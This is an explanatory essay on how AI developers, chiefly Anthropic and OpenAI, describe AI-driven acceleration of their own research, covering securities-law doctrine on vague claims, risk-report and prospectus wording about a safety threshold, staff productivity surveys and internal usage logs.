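AI developers also have to consider lawsuits when they describe their own research acceleration. Under US law, a developer may have to pay damages for publishing a wrong figure, but rarely for calling its progress "dramatic". Courts call such language *puffery*, meaning promotion too vague or general to count as a statement of fact.

### Where courts draw the line

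In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997), a federal appeals court considered advertisements that promoted a slow-growing lawn grass with the slogan "Less is More" and promised 50% less mowing. The court treated the slogan as puffery but let competitors challenge the mowing claim because it was specific and measurable.

Securities law reaches a similar result through *materiality*. The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to consider it important. Judges assume that no reasonable investor relies on general corporate optimism, so they usually dismiss suits over such statements early. If a company instead said that AI had doubled the speed of its research, and a judge let a suit over that claim go ahead, the shareholders' lawyers could demand the company's internal estimates and compare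 them with the claim.

A company can still be sued over a vague statement if its managers knew the statement was false. In *Novak v. Kasaks* (2000), an appeals court allowed a suit to continue against the clothing chain AnnTaylor, whose managers had described its inventory as "in good shape" while allegedly knowing that it was not. By the same reasoning, a developer whose own staff had concluded that AI was slowing them down could face a suit for saying "dramatically faster". But shareholders would have to show what the company knew, which would be difficult if it had never measured its speedup.

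Many claims about research acceleration are opinions. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had said it believed its contracts were legal in a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The government later sued over some of the contracts, and pension funds that had bought the shares also sued.

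An opinion can still create liability if the speaker doesn't hold it, or if it contains a false fact. It can also mislead by omission. Someone who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" will assume that the company looked into the question, perhaps by asking a lawyer. The statement may therefore be misleading if the company doesn't disclose that it never looked into the question, or that its lawyers said the opposite. The Court added that investors cannot expect to hear every fact against the opinion.

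The table shows roughly how these rules apply to claims of research acceleration. Its wording is invented, except for the code figure, which is Anthropic's.

| Statement | Likely treatment | What could make it actionable |
|---|---|---|
| "AI is transforming how we do research" | Puffery | Knowing that it isn't |
| "We believe AI has about doubled our research speed" | Opinion | Not believing it, or having no basis that a reader would expect |
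| "Our engineers merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024" | Fact | Logs that show a materially different number |

### Why a developer might leave out the number

Suppose a developer's internal estimates of its overall research speedup range from 1.4 to 2.6 times, with a best guess of 2. If it publishes "2" without qualification and investors later lose money, their lawyers can use the 1.4 estimate as evidence that the claim was misleading. Publishing the whole range would be accurate but sound unimpressive. The developer can instead call the speedup "dramatic", which is vague enough to fit every estimate in the range and which an optimistic investor may take to mean 3 times.

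A developer with a speedup of 1.1 can use the same vague word as one with a larger speedup. If the faster developer published its figure, it would take on a legal risk without getting much more credit, because outsiders couldn't verify the number.

Silence is often safer still. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that under the main rule against securities fraud, shareholders can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out, but not over a pure omission. A developer that publishes one figure may therefore have to add the context that keeps it from misleading, which it could usually have withheld by publishing nothing. This works against unraveling, in which companies with good results disclose them because silence looks bad.

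Developers still publish many figures, and the law helps explain which ones. Figures for merged code and agent running time come straight from logs, so a company can be confident that they are correct. It can then put these precise figures beside a vague statement that AI is speeding up its research and leave readers to connect the two. A reader may conclude that someone has measured the speed of research.

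The puffery doctrine in effect assumes that investors ignore promotional talk, as listeners ignore every message in the babbling equilibrium. If they do, the law can safely leave such talk alone. But if some investors believe it, the doctrine leaves companies free to influence them.

### People choose vagueness when the truth is awkward

Laboratory experiments suggest that people discover the advantages of vagueness even without legal advice. In *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2011) had pairs of participants decide in turn whether to contribute to a joint project. Only the leader, who moved first, knew whether the project's value was low, intermediate or high. At the intermediate value, both did better if both contributed, but each would have preferred to keep their own money while the other contributed. A leader who revealed this value gave the follower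 a reason not to contribute.

When leaders had to name an exact value, they often lied by saying that an intermediate value was high. When they could also send vague messages, they used those instead of lying about intermediate values. They didn't use them when the value was high, so followers could have inferred from a vague message that the value was intermediate. Followers didn't seem to realize this and mostly ignored the messages.

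Leaders in that experiment were free to lie. In *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021), senders had to tell the truth but could be vague, which is closer to the position of a company that fears a fraud suit. Senders with unfavorable information used vague messages to look better, and some receivers took those messages at face value. In the earlier example of developers with speedups of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the developer at 2 would truthfully say "at least 2", and some investors would think its speedup was 3.

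Neither experiment involved companies or lawyers, and the stakes were small. But the experiments show that a rule against lying can leave a good deal of room to mislead, particularly when the audience doesn't ask why a message is vague.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Companies can also be vague about acceleration they have reason to play down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered its models as of July 15. In the public version, the company said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filter off* repeated the claim almost unchanged, describing research as significantly faster but "not yet twice as fast".

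Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The threshold is reached if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace at which its models' capabilities improve doubles.

For the doubling to count, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The new pace must also be twice the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that continuing the trend would bring even greater acceleration.

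In Anthropic's example of a normal year, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so what it calls effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, and effective scale would grow about 81-fold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the August report with the private version, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

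In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean about 76-fold growth in a year, which is hard to tell apart from the 81-fold growth at a factor of 2. Someone who read "less than 2" and pictured 1.5 would expect 27-fold growth. The public statement was consistent with the company's best estimate but a poor guide to it.

A very sceptical reader could have guessed the figure more accurately. Under the theory of unraveling, if a speaker knows its figure and wants to look slow, readers should take "less than 2" to mean only just less than 2. That would have been almost exactly right here, since the estimate was 1.97. This doesn't prove that Anthropic wanted to look slow, because a writer could summarize 1.97 as "less than 2" without much thought.

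Crossing the threshold has limited consequences for Anthropic. Its planned measures at that point include security research, comprehensive logging of AI development, tests of its models' behavior, and progress reports that outsiders review. The company does not promise to stop or slow down, and it says it cannot commit to following its more demanding industry-wide recommendations on its own. Anthropic therefore has some reason to prefer a figure below 2, but less than it would if crossing the threshold required a pause.

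Anthropic also had substantive reasons for caution. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the August report attributed the speedup of 2025 mainly to factors other than AI, with fair confidence, but called AI "a key factor" in the faster trends that followed. A pace slightly above 2 would therefore not have been enough to establish that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because the company would still have had to judge how much of the pace came from automation. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July 15. METR called a crossing plausible, which is a weaker claim than that Anthropic was wrong.

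Anthropic regarded the threshold of 2 as "a potential early warning" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*), not as the point at which disaster begins. The company worries most about a year in which effective scale grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold. But an early warning is most useful when people know that the threshold may soon be reached, and the public sentence gave little hint of that.

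Anthropic's stated reason for redactions explains only part of this. Its policy lets it remove sensitive details from risk reports, such as details about training methods. It told METR that it had redacted parts of METR's separate measurement of acceleration to protect information that could speed up competitors. A detailed indicator might do that, but it is harder to see what a rival could learn from the words "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", beyond the fact that Anthropic was doing well.

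"Not yet" also covered only part of the company's own test. Anthropic's policy, which took effect on July 8, a week before the date the report covers, counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has observed. Readers told only that research was not yet twice as fast could not know whether Anthropic expected it to be.

METR could object to the wording because it contained a number, but much of the language in safety reports is harder to test. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was "very low". However, nobody can calculate a precise value for the risk to check that description against. Mowshowitz complains that terms such as "very low" and "low" have no strict definition, so the final choice between them comes down to an overall impression.

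### The prospectus

On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which includes a preliminary prospectus for investors. The cover warns that the information is "not complete and may be changed", and Anthropic changed its text on acceleration twice within about two weeks. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the November 2 amendment, which said that internal estimates and expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later, Anthropic announced in a second amendment that it had met the threshold.

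Zinner compares the three filings with the system card, a safety document that accompanies a new model, for Claude Mythos 5.2.

| Date (2026) | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Original filing | It "may not identify a significant acceleration" until afterward |
| November 2 | First amendment | It had "in the past not identified" one until afterward, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
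| November 9 | System card | Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | "we have met this threshold", based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

The November 10 determination concerns where the company's research is heading, so it does not contradict the system card, which concerns a single model. It doesn't directly contradict the August report either, since Anthropic based the determination on expectations and not on what it had observed from current models. Still, the emphasis differs greatly. In August the company told the public that it had not reached a factor of 2, and in November it told investors that it had met the threshold.

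Legal liability is one possible explanation. A company is liable for a material false statement in its registration statement even if the mistake was innocent. Congress gave listed companies some protection for forecasts in 1995, but excluded initial public offerings. Courts have also objected when companies describe something as a possibility after it has already happened. In 2021, the federal appeals court that covers California let a suit against Google's parent, Alphabet, proceed on this ground. Shareholders alleged that the company had warned of possible privacy problems without disclosing one it had already found.

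Anthropic's first amendment corrected this kind of wording. In October the company warned that it might fail to notice an acceleration in time, and in November it admitted that this had already happened. A securities lawyer who knew the facts would probably have asked for that change.

But the facts may have changed too, and the company could have revised its text without a lawyer overruling anyone. METR's team was studying acceleration at the company until late October and published its findings on November 5, between the two amendments. Anthropic was also preparing a new model and may have had better forecasts than in August. Rijo notes that the main purpose of the first amendment was to add third-quarter financial results, so the company had an ordinary occasion to update its safety text.

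For at least a few days, the clearest statement that Anthropic had met a major safety threshold was in a document written for potential investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, and in the system card the company promised only to publish more soon on trends in acceleration. Liability seems a likely reason for putting the statement in the investor document, even if it had nothing to do with the judgment that the threshold had been met.

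The prospectus is more candid than the August report on this point, but no more precise. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. In explaining the risks of relying on its own systems, it used a phrase that is easier to defend than a percentage, writing that its models produce "a large and growing share of our code" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

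A prospectus also gives a company reason to overstate risks, because investors who lose money may sue over a risk it left out but have little reason to sue over one it exaggerated. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) counts about 90 pages of possible problems in a document of roughly 300. Lawyers check the risk section, but its statements are not necessarily the company's most accurate estimates, because the lawyers may have pushed the wording toward admitting too much. In a risk report, the company's interest in looking safe may lead it to understate the risks instead.

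Other parts of the same filing are still enthusiastic. ABC News quotes Anthropic's belief that AI will transform the economy in ways "greater than the impact of industrialization, electricity, semiconductors, and the internet". This sounds like a sincere opinion about a distant outcome, and it would be hard to sue over. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan, while Anthropic tries to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If that reading is right, Anthropic is disclosing faster research as a risk and also selling it.

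### Cases against exaggerated AI claims

Regulators do punish some false claims about AI, which they call *AI washing*. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its first such cases, against two investment advisers. Delphia had told clients that it used their data in machine learning to choose investments, but the SEC found that it had not. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and could not back this up. Delphia paid $225,000 to settle, and Global Predictions paid $175,000.

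Several cases from 2025 concerned how much work the AI actually did. In January, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people had to help with the vast majority of orders. In April, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers overseas completed them by hand. Prosecutors said the app's actual automation rate was effectively zero.

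The same month, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, announced a settlement with Workado over its tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado had advertised 98% accuracy, but the commission said independent tests on general-purpose text had found 53%. The commission would have had a harder case if Workado had instead called the tool "remarkably accurate".

In each of these cases, investigators could compare a claim with something definite, such as an order completed by a person or a test score. None of the cases concerned how much faster AI made a company's own research. The Delphia case comes closest, because the company misdescribed its internal methods, but the question was whether it had used the data at all.

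If a developer claimed that AI wrote 90% of its code but its logs showed 40%, a regulator could bring a case against it. A claim that AI had doubled the speed of research would be much harder to prosecute, because the regulator would need its own estimate of how fast the research would have gone without AI. The developer could answer with another estimate and call the difference a matter of opinion.

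## Employee surveys as a source of speedup figures

The simplest way for a developer to get a speedup figure is to ask its researchers how much AI helps them. A survey is cheap and quick, and it can cover a model that nobody outside the company has used. But the figure depends on whom the company asks, what it asks and how it averages the answers.

### From answers to a speedup figure

A company could truthfully publish different speedup figures from the same survey, depending on which average it uses. Suppose five researchers estimate how many times more productive AI makes them, and they answer 1.3, 1.5, 2, 3 and 8. The median is 2, the arithmetic mean is about 3.2, and the geometric mean (the fifth root of their product) is about 2.5.

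If the five respondents produced equal amounts before the speedup and their outputs add up, the arithmetic mean is the right choice, but half of the total comes from the person who answered 8. The geometric mean makes more sense if people tend to be wrong by a factor, so that they are as likely to report half the true speedup as double. The median would stay the same if the highest answer were 80 instead of 8.

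The choice of respondents also matters. Anthropic explained in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but people who rarely use a model can't judge it well. Earlier surveys had focused on heavy users, so the company added people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance, and their estimates were more modest.

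Respondents also have to decide what "productive" means. METR's report on its survey of technical workers gives the example of someone who spends four hours of a forty-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken thirty times as long by hand. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so she could truthfully say that AI made her 3.9 times as fast. But she would never have spent 120 hours on the website, and if it adds little to her research, AI has hardly changed the value of her week's work.

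Finally, a speedup figure relative to working without AI includes everything that earlier models contributed. If a researcher's output had already doubled with last year's model, a fourfold figure means that the new model doubled it again. Working without AI also becomes harder to remember the longer people use it.

### What Anthropic's staff answered

In 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. It reported that, on average, they said they used Claude in 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. The first item on the questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, was the respondent's name, so employees who thought little of the company's product might have hesitated to say so.

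The Opus 4.6 survey covered only sixteen people. They estimated gains from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. A gain of 100% means twice the output, so the estimates ranged from 1.3x to 8x. If all sixteen answered and only one said 700%, the mean gain without that person would have been about 115%.

In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reported that technical staff's estimates of their speedup compared with no AI varied widely, with a geometric mean "on the order of 4×". Anthropic did not give the survey question or the number of respondents. In May, METR described the survey as a Slack poll of 130 people, and Anthropic's June essay gave a median of about four.

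| Survey | Respondents | Reported result, as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff survey, 2025 | 132 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | 2 (median), 2.5 (arithmetic mean) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 | About 4 (median and geometric mean) |

The averages of 4 for Mythos Preview and 2.5 for Opus 4.6 can't be compared directly, because the first is a geometric mean and the second is an arithmetic mean. A geometric mean is never higher than an arithmetic mean of the same answers, so using the same kind of average for both would show a larger increase than the 1.6 times obtained by dividing 4 by 2.5. The respondents also differed, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the rise comes from that.

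Anthropic has since disclosed less. In the July system card for Claude Opus 5, the company wrote that it combines "direct productivity estimates" with data on usage and output, but publishes little of this for competitive reasons. It gave only its overall assessment, that AI had not yet caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The September card for Mythos 5.1 has no new figure from a staff survey.

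### The chief executive's 15–20%

In February 2026, the same month as the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models provided perhaps a 15–20% "total factor speed up", compared with about 5% six months earlier. The median employee in the survey had estimated a much larger gain of 100%.

Both could be sincere, because the employees were judging their own productivity and Amodei was probably judging the progress of the whole company. In the simple model from the first section, a twofold researcher uplift would raise the rate of capability progress by about 20%. The close match with Amodei's figure is partly luck, since the model is crude and he did not say exactly what he meant by "total". He may also have thought his staff were overestimating their own gains.

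### The dispute over the fourfold figure

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, did not believe that Mythos Preview made Anthropic's staff four times as productive in the most natural sense of the words. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), he listed four things that "productivity uplift" could mean:

- Researcher uplift, or how many times faster everyone would have to work to do equally well without AI.
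- How many times larger the staff would have to be, without AI, for the company to do equally well.
- How many times longer the work that people actually did last week would have taken without AI.
- What share of the work AI does.

These measures could give very different numbers for the same lab. Greenblatt thinks that multiplying the number of staff is much less useful than multiplying everyone's speed, so matching the same AI help would take a larger multiple of staff than of speed. The third measure includes the website that nobody would have built by hand. On the fourth, an AI that does 90% of the work may be far less useful than a tenfold researcher uplift.

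Greenblatt himself estimated the researcher uplift from Mythos Preview at about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. He called this a low-confidence, low-precision guess. He thought that Anthropic employees who had considered the question in some detail would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

If Greenblatt came to believe the uplift was fourfold, he would expect AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four, and to match human researchers at AI research in 2.5 years instead of five.

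Anthropic's comments on the figure give a reason to doubt that it measures researcher uplift. The company estimated that doubling overall progress would require an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than the one it observed, or around fortyfold. Greenblatt thinks about fivefold would be enough, and Cotra's estimate was four to nine. Either Anthropic expects much less progress from a given increase in labor than these outsiders do, or its fourfold figure measures a different quantity from theirs. Greenblatt asked the company to clarify which explanation is correct.

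One reply to Greenblatt is that the employees could be right about their own speedup even if the company isn't moving four times as fast, because the work they can't speed up delays the rest. Greenblatt accepts this in principle but doubts that it explains most of the gap. The reply also supports what the employees say about themselves more than it supports the figure, since researcher uplift is supposed to account for such bottlenecks.

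People who have just received a new model tend to think of the tasks that used to fill their days. They may not yet have noticed that other tasks, which the model barely helps with, now take up most of their time. But a company can move people and money to whatever is slowing it down, so a bottleneck need not last.

Others asked what evidence would satisfy a sceptic if a poll of the company's own researchers did not. Greenblatt's estimate is no better supported than Anthropic's. He relied on conversations with employees and his own use of the models, and readers can't check how he got from those to 1.55. But he did say what his number means, so someone with better evidence could show it is wrong.

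Anthropic answered some of the criticism in the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, which included more results from its surveys about Mythos Preview. According to Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), staff answered separately about week-long tasks with and without a clear scope. They thought the model would probably manage the clearly scoped tasks within three months, and gave it nearly even odds on the others. These answers give more information about what the model can do than a single multiple does, but they don't show what the fourfold figure measures.

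### How well people judge their own speed

The best-known evidence on self-reports comes from a randomized trial METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI, and the developers recorded how long the work took.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but the developers believed afterwards that AI had saved them about 20% of their time.

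The slowdown finding is out of date, because the developers were using the tools of early 2025. The misjudgment may persist, but it doesn't fully explain the dispute over Mythos Preview. The developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 119/80, or 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated theirs by the same factor, their true multiple would be about 2.7, still well above Greenblatt's 1.55. For his figure to be right, the staff must have made larger errors than the developers did, or many of them must have answered a different question from the one he has in mind.

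METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, it announced that the results were unreliable (METR, 2026). The original developers now took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two.

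Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two that take twenty hours each without it but two hours each with it. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 44. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, METR sees only the other eight and finds no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low and that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but it considers the trial very weak evidence of how much. An AI company that tried the same experiment would have the same problem, and probably a worse one, because its staff use AI so heavily.

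Between February and April 2026, METR therefore tried a more careful survey. It asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about speed, meaning how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and about value. METR worded the value question in three ways, including how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of the respondent, also without AI, a team would need to hire as a replacement.

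The median answer for speed was 3, but the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2. METR had expected a gap, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and was surprised that it wasn't larger. It suspects that Anthropic's respondents were also thinking about speed. If so, much of the fourfold figure may come from work of little value.

Asking about value doesn't remove the other errors. Two of METR's questions should have produced roughly equivalent answers, but did not. METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

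METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have corrected, or overcorrected, for the overconfidence METR found in 2025. AI may also be less suited to their work. The sample is weak, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

Anthropic has some direct evidence that its employees overestimate what AI contributes. In the first weeks after Mythos Preview became available inside the company, employees claimed several times that it had independently delivered a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a human had specified. Anthropic notes that it checked only positive claims, so it would not have found contributions that people had overlooked.

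METR later commented on the fourfold figure in Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 system card. It suspected that the staff's estimates "may have been overestimated", but it had not studied Anthropic's method and offered no number of its own.

### When a survey decides a safety question

Anthropic has also used surveys to judge whether its models had reached a safety threshold. For Opus 4.6, the threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The model had already passed most of the company's automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on surveying the same sixteen employees. It asked them whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given better tools.

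Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Some of the five in the minority had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with their view, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic then reported that none of the sixteen believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

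The follow-up was sensible, and the answers showed that the question had been unclear. But Anthropic describes no similar conversation with the eleven people who had said no. If some of them had imagined too high a threshold, nobody would have found out. Following up only with people who said yes can lower the number of yes answers but can't raise it.

METR reviewed the use of this survey in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticized the small sample, the overly coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR's more fundamental objection was that the report's overall argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could entirely replace a researcher.

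METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and it published a second version of its review to cover the changes.

Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview addressed some of these objections. The productivity poll was much larger, and the company discussed whether AI might speed up research without replacing researchers. But only eighteen people answered the new survey about replacement. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of improvements to its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as they had the previous time, but it did not do so.

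### What a better survey would publish

Anthropic could fix many of these problems without revealing anything about how it trains its models. Greenblatt asks for the exact question and the time that people spent answering it, and METR for a carefully defined measure and a large enough sample. With a few additions that follow from the problems above, a useful report would include:

- the exact wording of the question, including what "without AI" means;
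- how the company chose the respondents, how many it asked and how many replied;
- the full distribution of answers, with the median and both means;
- separate results for speed and value;
- any answers that the company changed, excluded or followed up, and its rule for doing so;
- whether the company itself believes the result, and if not, what it believes instead.

Greenblatt would also like to know what particular leaders think, such as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, and would prefer that an outside party run the survey the same way at every company. If Anthropic considers its poll too casual to mean much, he would rather it say so or leave the figure out.

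There is less agreement about whom to ask. Greenblatt cares more that respondents understand the different meanings of uplift than that they form a representative sample. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, whose answers about their colleagues might be more grounded than the colleagues' own. But managers may have reasons to believe that an expensive tool is working. A company could survey all of these groups and publish the results separately. If managers reported a 1.5x speedup and their staff reported 4x, the difference would be informative even if nobody knew who was right.

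METR also suggests attaching real consequences to the answers. In its survey, the median participant said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but nobody had to pay. METR proposes repeating the question and then taking the tools away from some participants for a month. Participants would have a reason to think harder about their answers, and the company could see how much they produced without AI.

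## Internal telemetry: what activity logs prove

A developer can avoid the memory and wording problems of polls by counting what its staff do instead of asking them. Its systems already keep *telemetry*, automatic records of things like agents' running time, tokens used and code added. These records are much better evidence of activity than a poll. But the company still has to decide what to count and what to divide it by before it can publish a figure from them.

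### One request and the records it leaves

Suppose a researcher asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code by itself, to test whether a change to the training method helps a small model learn faster. The software logs the time, her account and the text of the prompt. Someone else, or another AI model, has to decide whether the request counts as research or maintenance and estimate how long the job would have taken by hand.

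The agent starts three subagents, and all four run for two hours. That makes eight agent-hours, or one agent-workday. The timer is exact, but the company has to decide whether to count time agents spend waiting for a free computer.

During those two hours, the agents read and write five million tokens. The system counts every token and can convert the total into dollars using a price list, but the total doesn't show what the tokens were used for.

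The agents then launch twelve training runs. Nine crash because of the same typing error and three finish. The program that assigns jobs to chips records twelve jobs, which the company could report as one, three or twelve experiments.

Finally, the researcher merges 400 lines into the company's shared codebase. The agent wrote 300 of them, but she rewrote 60 of those, and a formatting tool produced the other 100. The agent's share is 75% if the company counts first drafts and 60% if it counts final versions. If it counts final versions and leaves out the tool's lines, the share is 80%.

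The change to the training method turns out not to help. That is useful to know, but the totals in the activity logs would be the same if the change had been a breakthrough.

### OpenAI's figures for August 2026

OpenAI's September publication has data from most of these steps. At the start of 2026, the median member of its research organization made modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median member was using more than $600 worth of tokens a day, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. These figures are based on the prices an outside customer would pay, which may differ greatly from what the tokens cost OpenAI. OpenAI uses "researcher" for everyone in the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

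Willison (2026) thought the chart of the median researcher's use best illustrated the rapid growth of agent use at the company. It is good evidence of that growth, since a few enthusiasts have little effect on a median.

The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday is more sensitive to heavy users, because it compares totals. If one of ten researchers keeps eight agents running for 24 hours, those agents contribute 24 agent-workdays. If the other nine researchers use seven between them, the group reaches 3.1 per person, even though those nine average less than one.

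eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio into 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, counting parallel agents and subagents separately. Because one agent running around the clock counts as three agent-workdays, a single agent per researcher, left on day and night, would almost produce OpenAI's figure. Before June, the agents' total running time was still below the total for human labor.

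OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Use of Codex, the company's coding agent, also rose over the same period. OpenAI notes that its computing power grew significantly too, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

The average number of experiments per active experimenter can also rise simply because less active people stop running them. If ten people run 100 experiments, the average is 10. If the five least active, who ran 10 of those between them, then stop, the total falls to 90 but the average rises to 18.

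Totals can also hide a change in what the work is for. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of signs that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Total use in these workloads hardly changed, although researchers had lost access to much of their work on the company's newest models. In the weeks before that, most Astra-class runs, measured by chip allocation, were meant to test safety and security improvements.

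### Sorting tokens by type of work

OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens by research task, using a list from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) adapts a method economists use to study automation, in which they break a job into tasks and ask which ones machines can do. It divides AI research into more than sixty tasks across six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analyzing results, and communicating them.

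Epoch AI wanted a list like this because forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure. It suggested using the categories to sort companies' internal usage logs, and OpenAI did so less than three months later. Epoch AI also rated how far AI had automated each task, from 0 for no use to 5 for work with little or no human involvement, and called the ratings quite subjective.

In January, most of OpenAI's agent tokens went to research and infrastructure code. Every category had grown by August, notably technical help and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of what the agents wrote.

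This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities, but it is only weak evidence for that statement. Tokens measure length, and an agent can recommend canceling a month-long project in one paragraph, while a routine script may fill many pages. Even if researchers usually followed such recommendations, planning would still account for a negligible share of tokens.

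OpenAI has separate evidence that agents are giving researchers more technical help. Researchers were posting less in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that absorbed those requests. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. These declines are useful evidence because nobody could produce them just by running more agents. They suggest that agents now answer many of the questions colleagues used to answer, but they don't show how much time this saves.

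### When an AI system grades the work

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several of these groups. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The success rates exclude sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose 45 of 100 sessions succeed, 15 fail and 40 are unclear. The success rate is 75% without the unclear sessions and 45% if they count as failures. Leaving them out is reasonable if they resemble the rest, but outcomes are probably hardest to judge for vague, difficult research questions.

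Anthropic applies a stricter rule to sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude judges a session successful only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, Anthropic reports a success rate of 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

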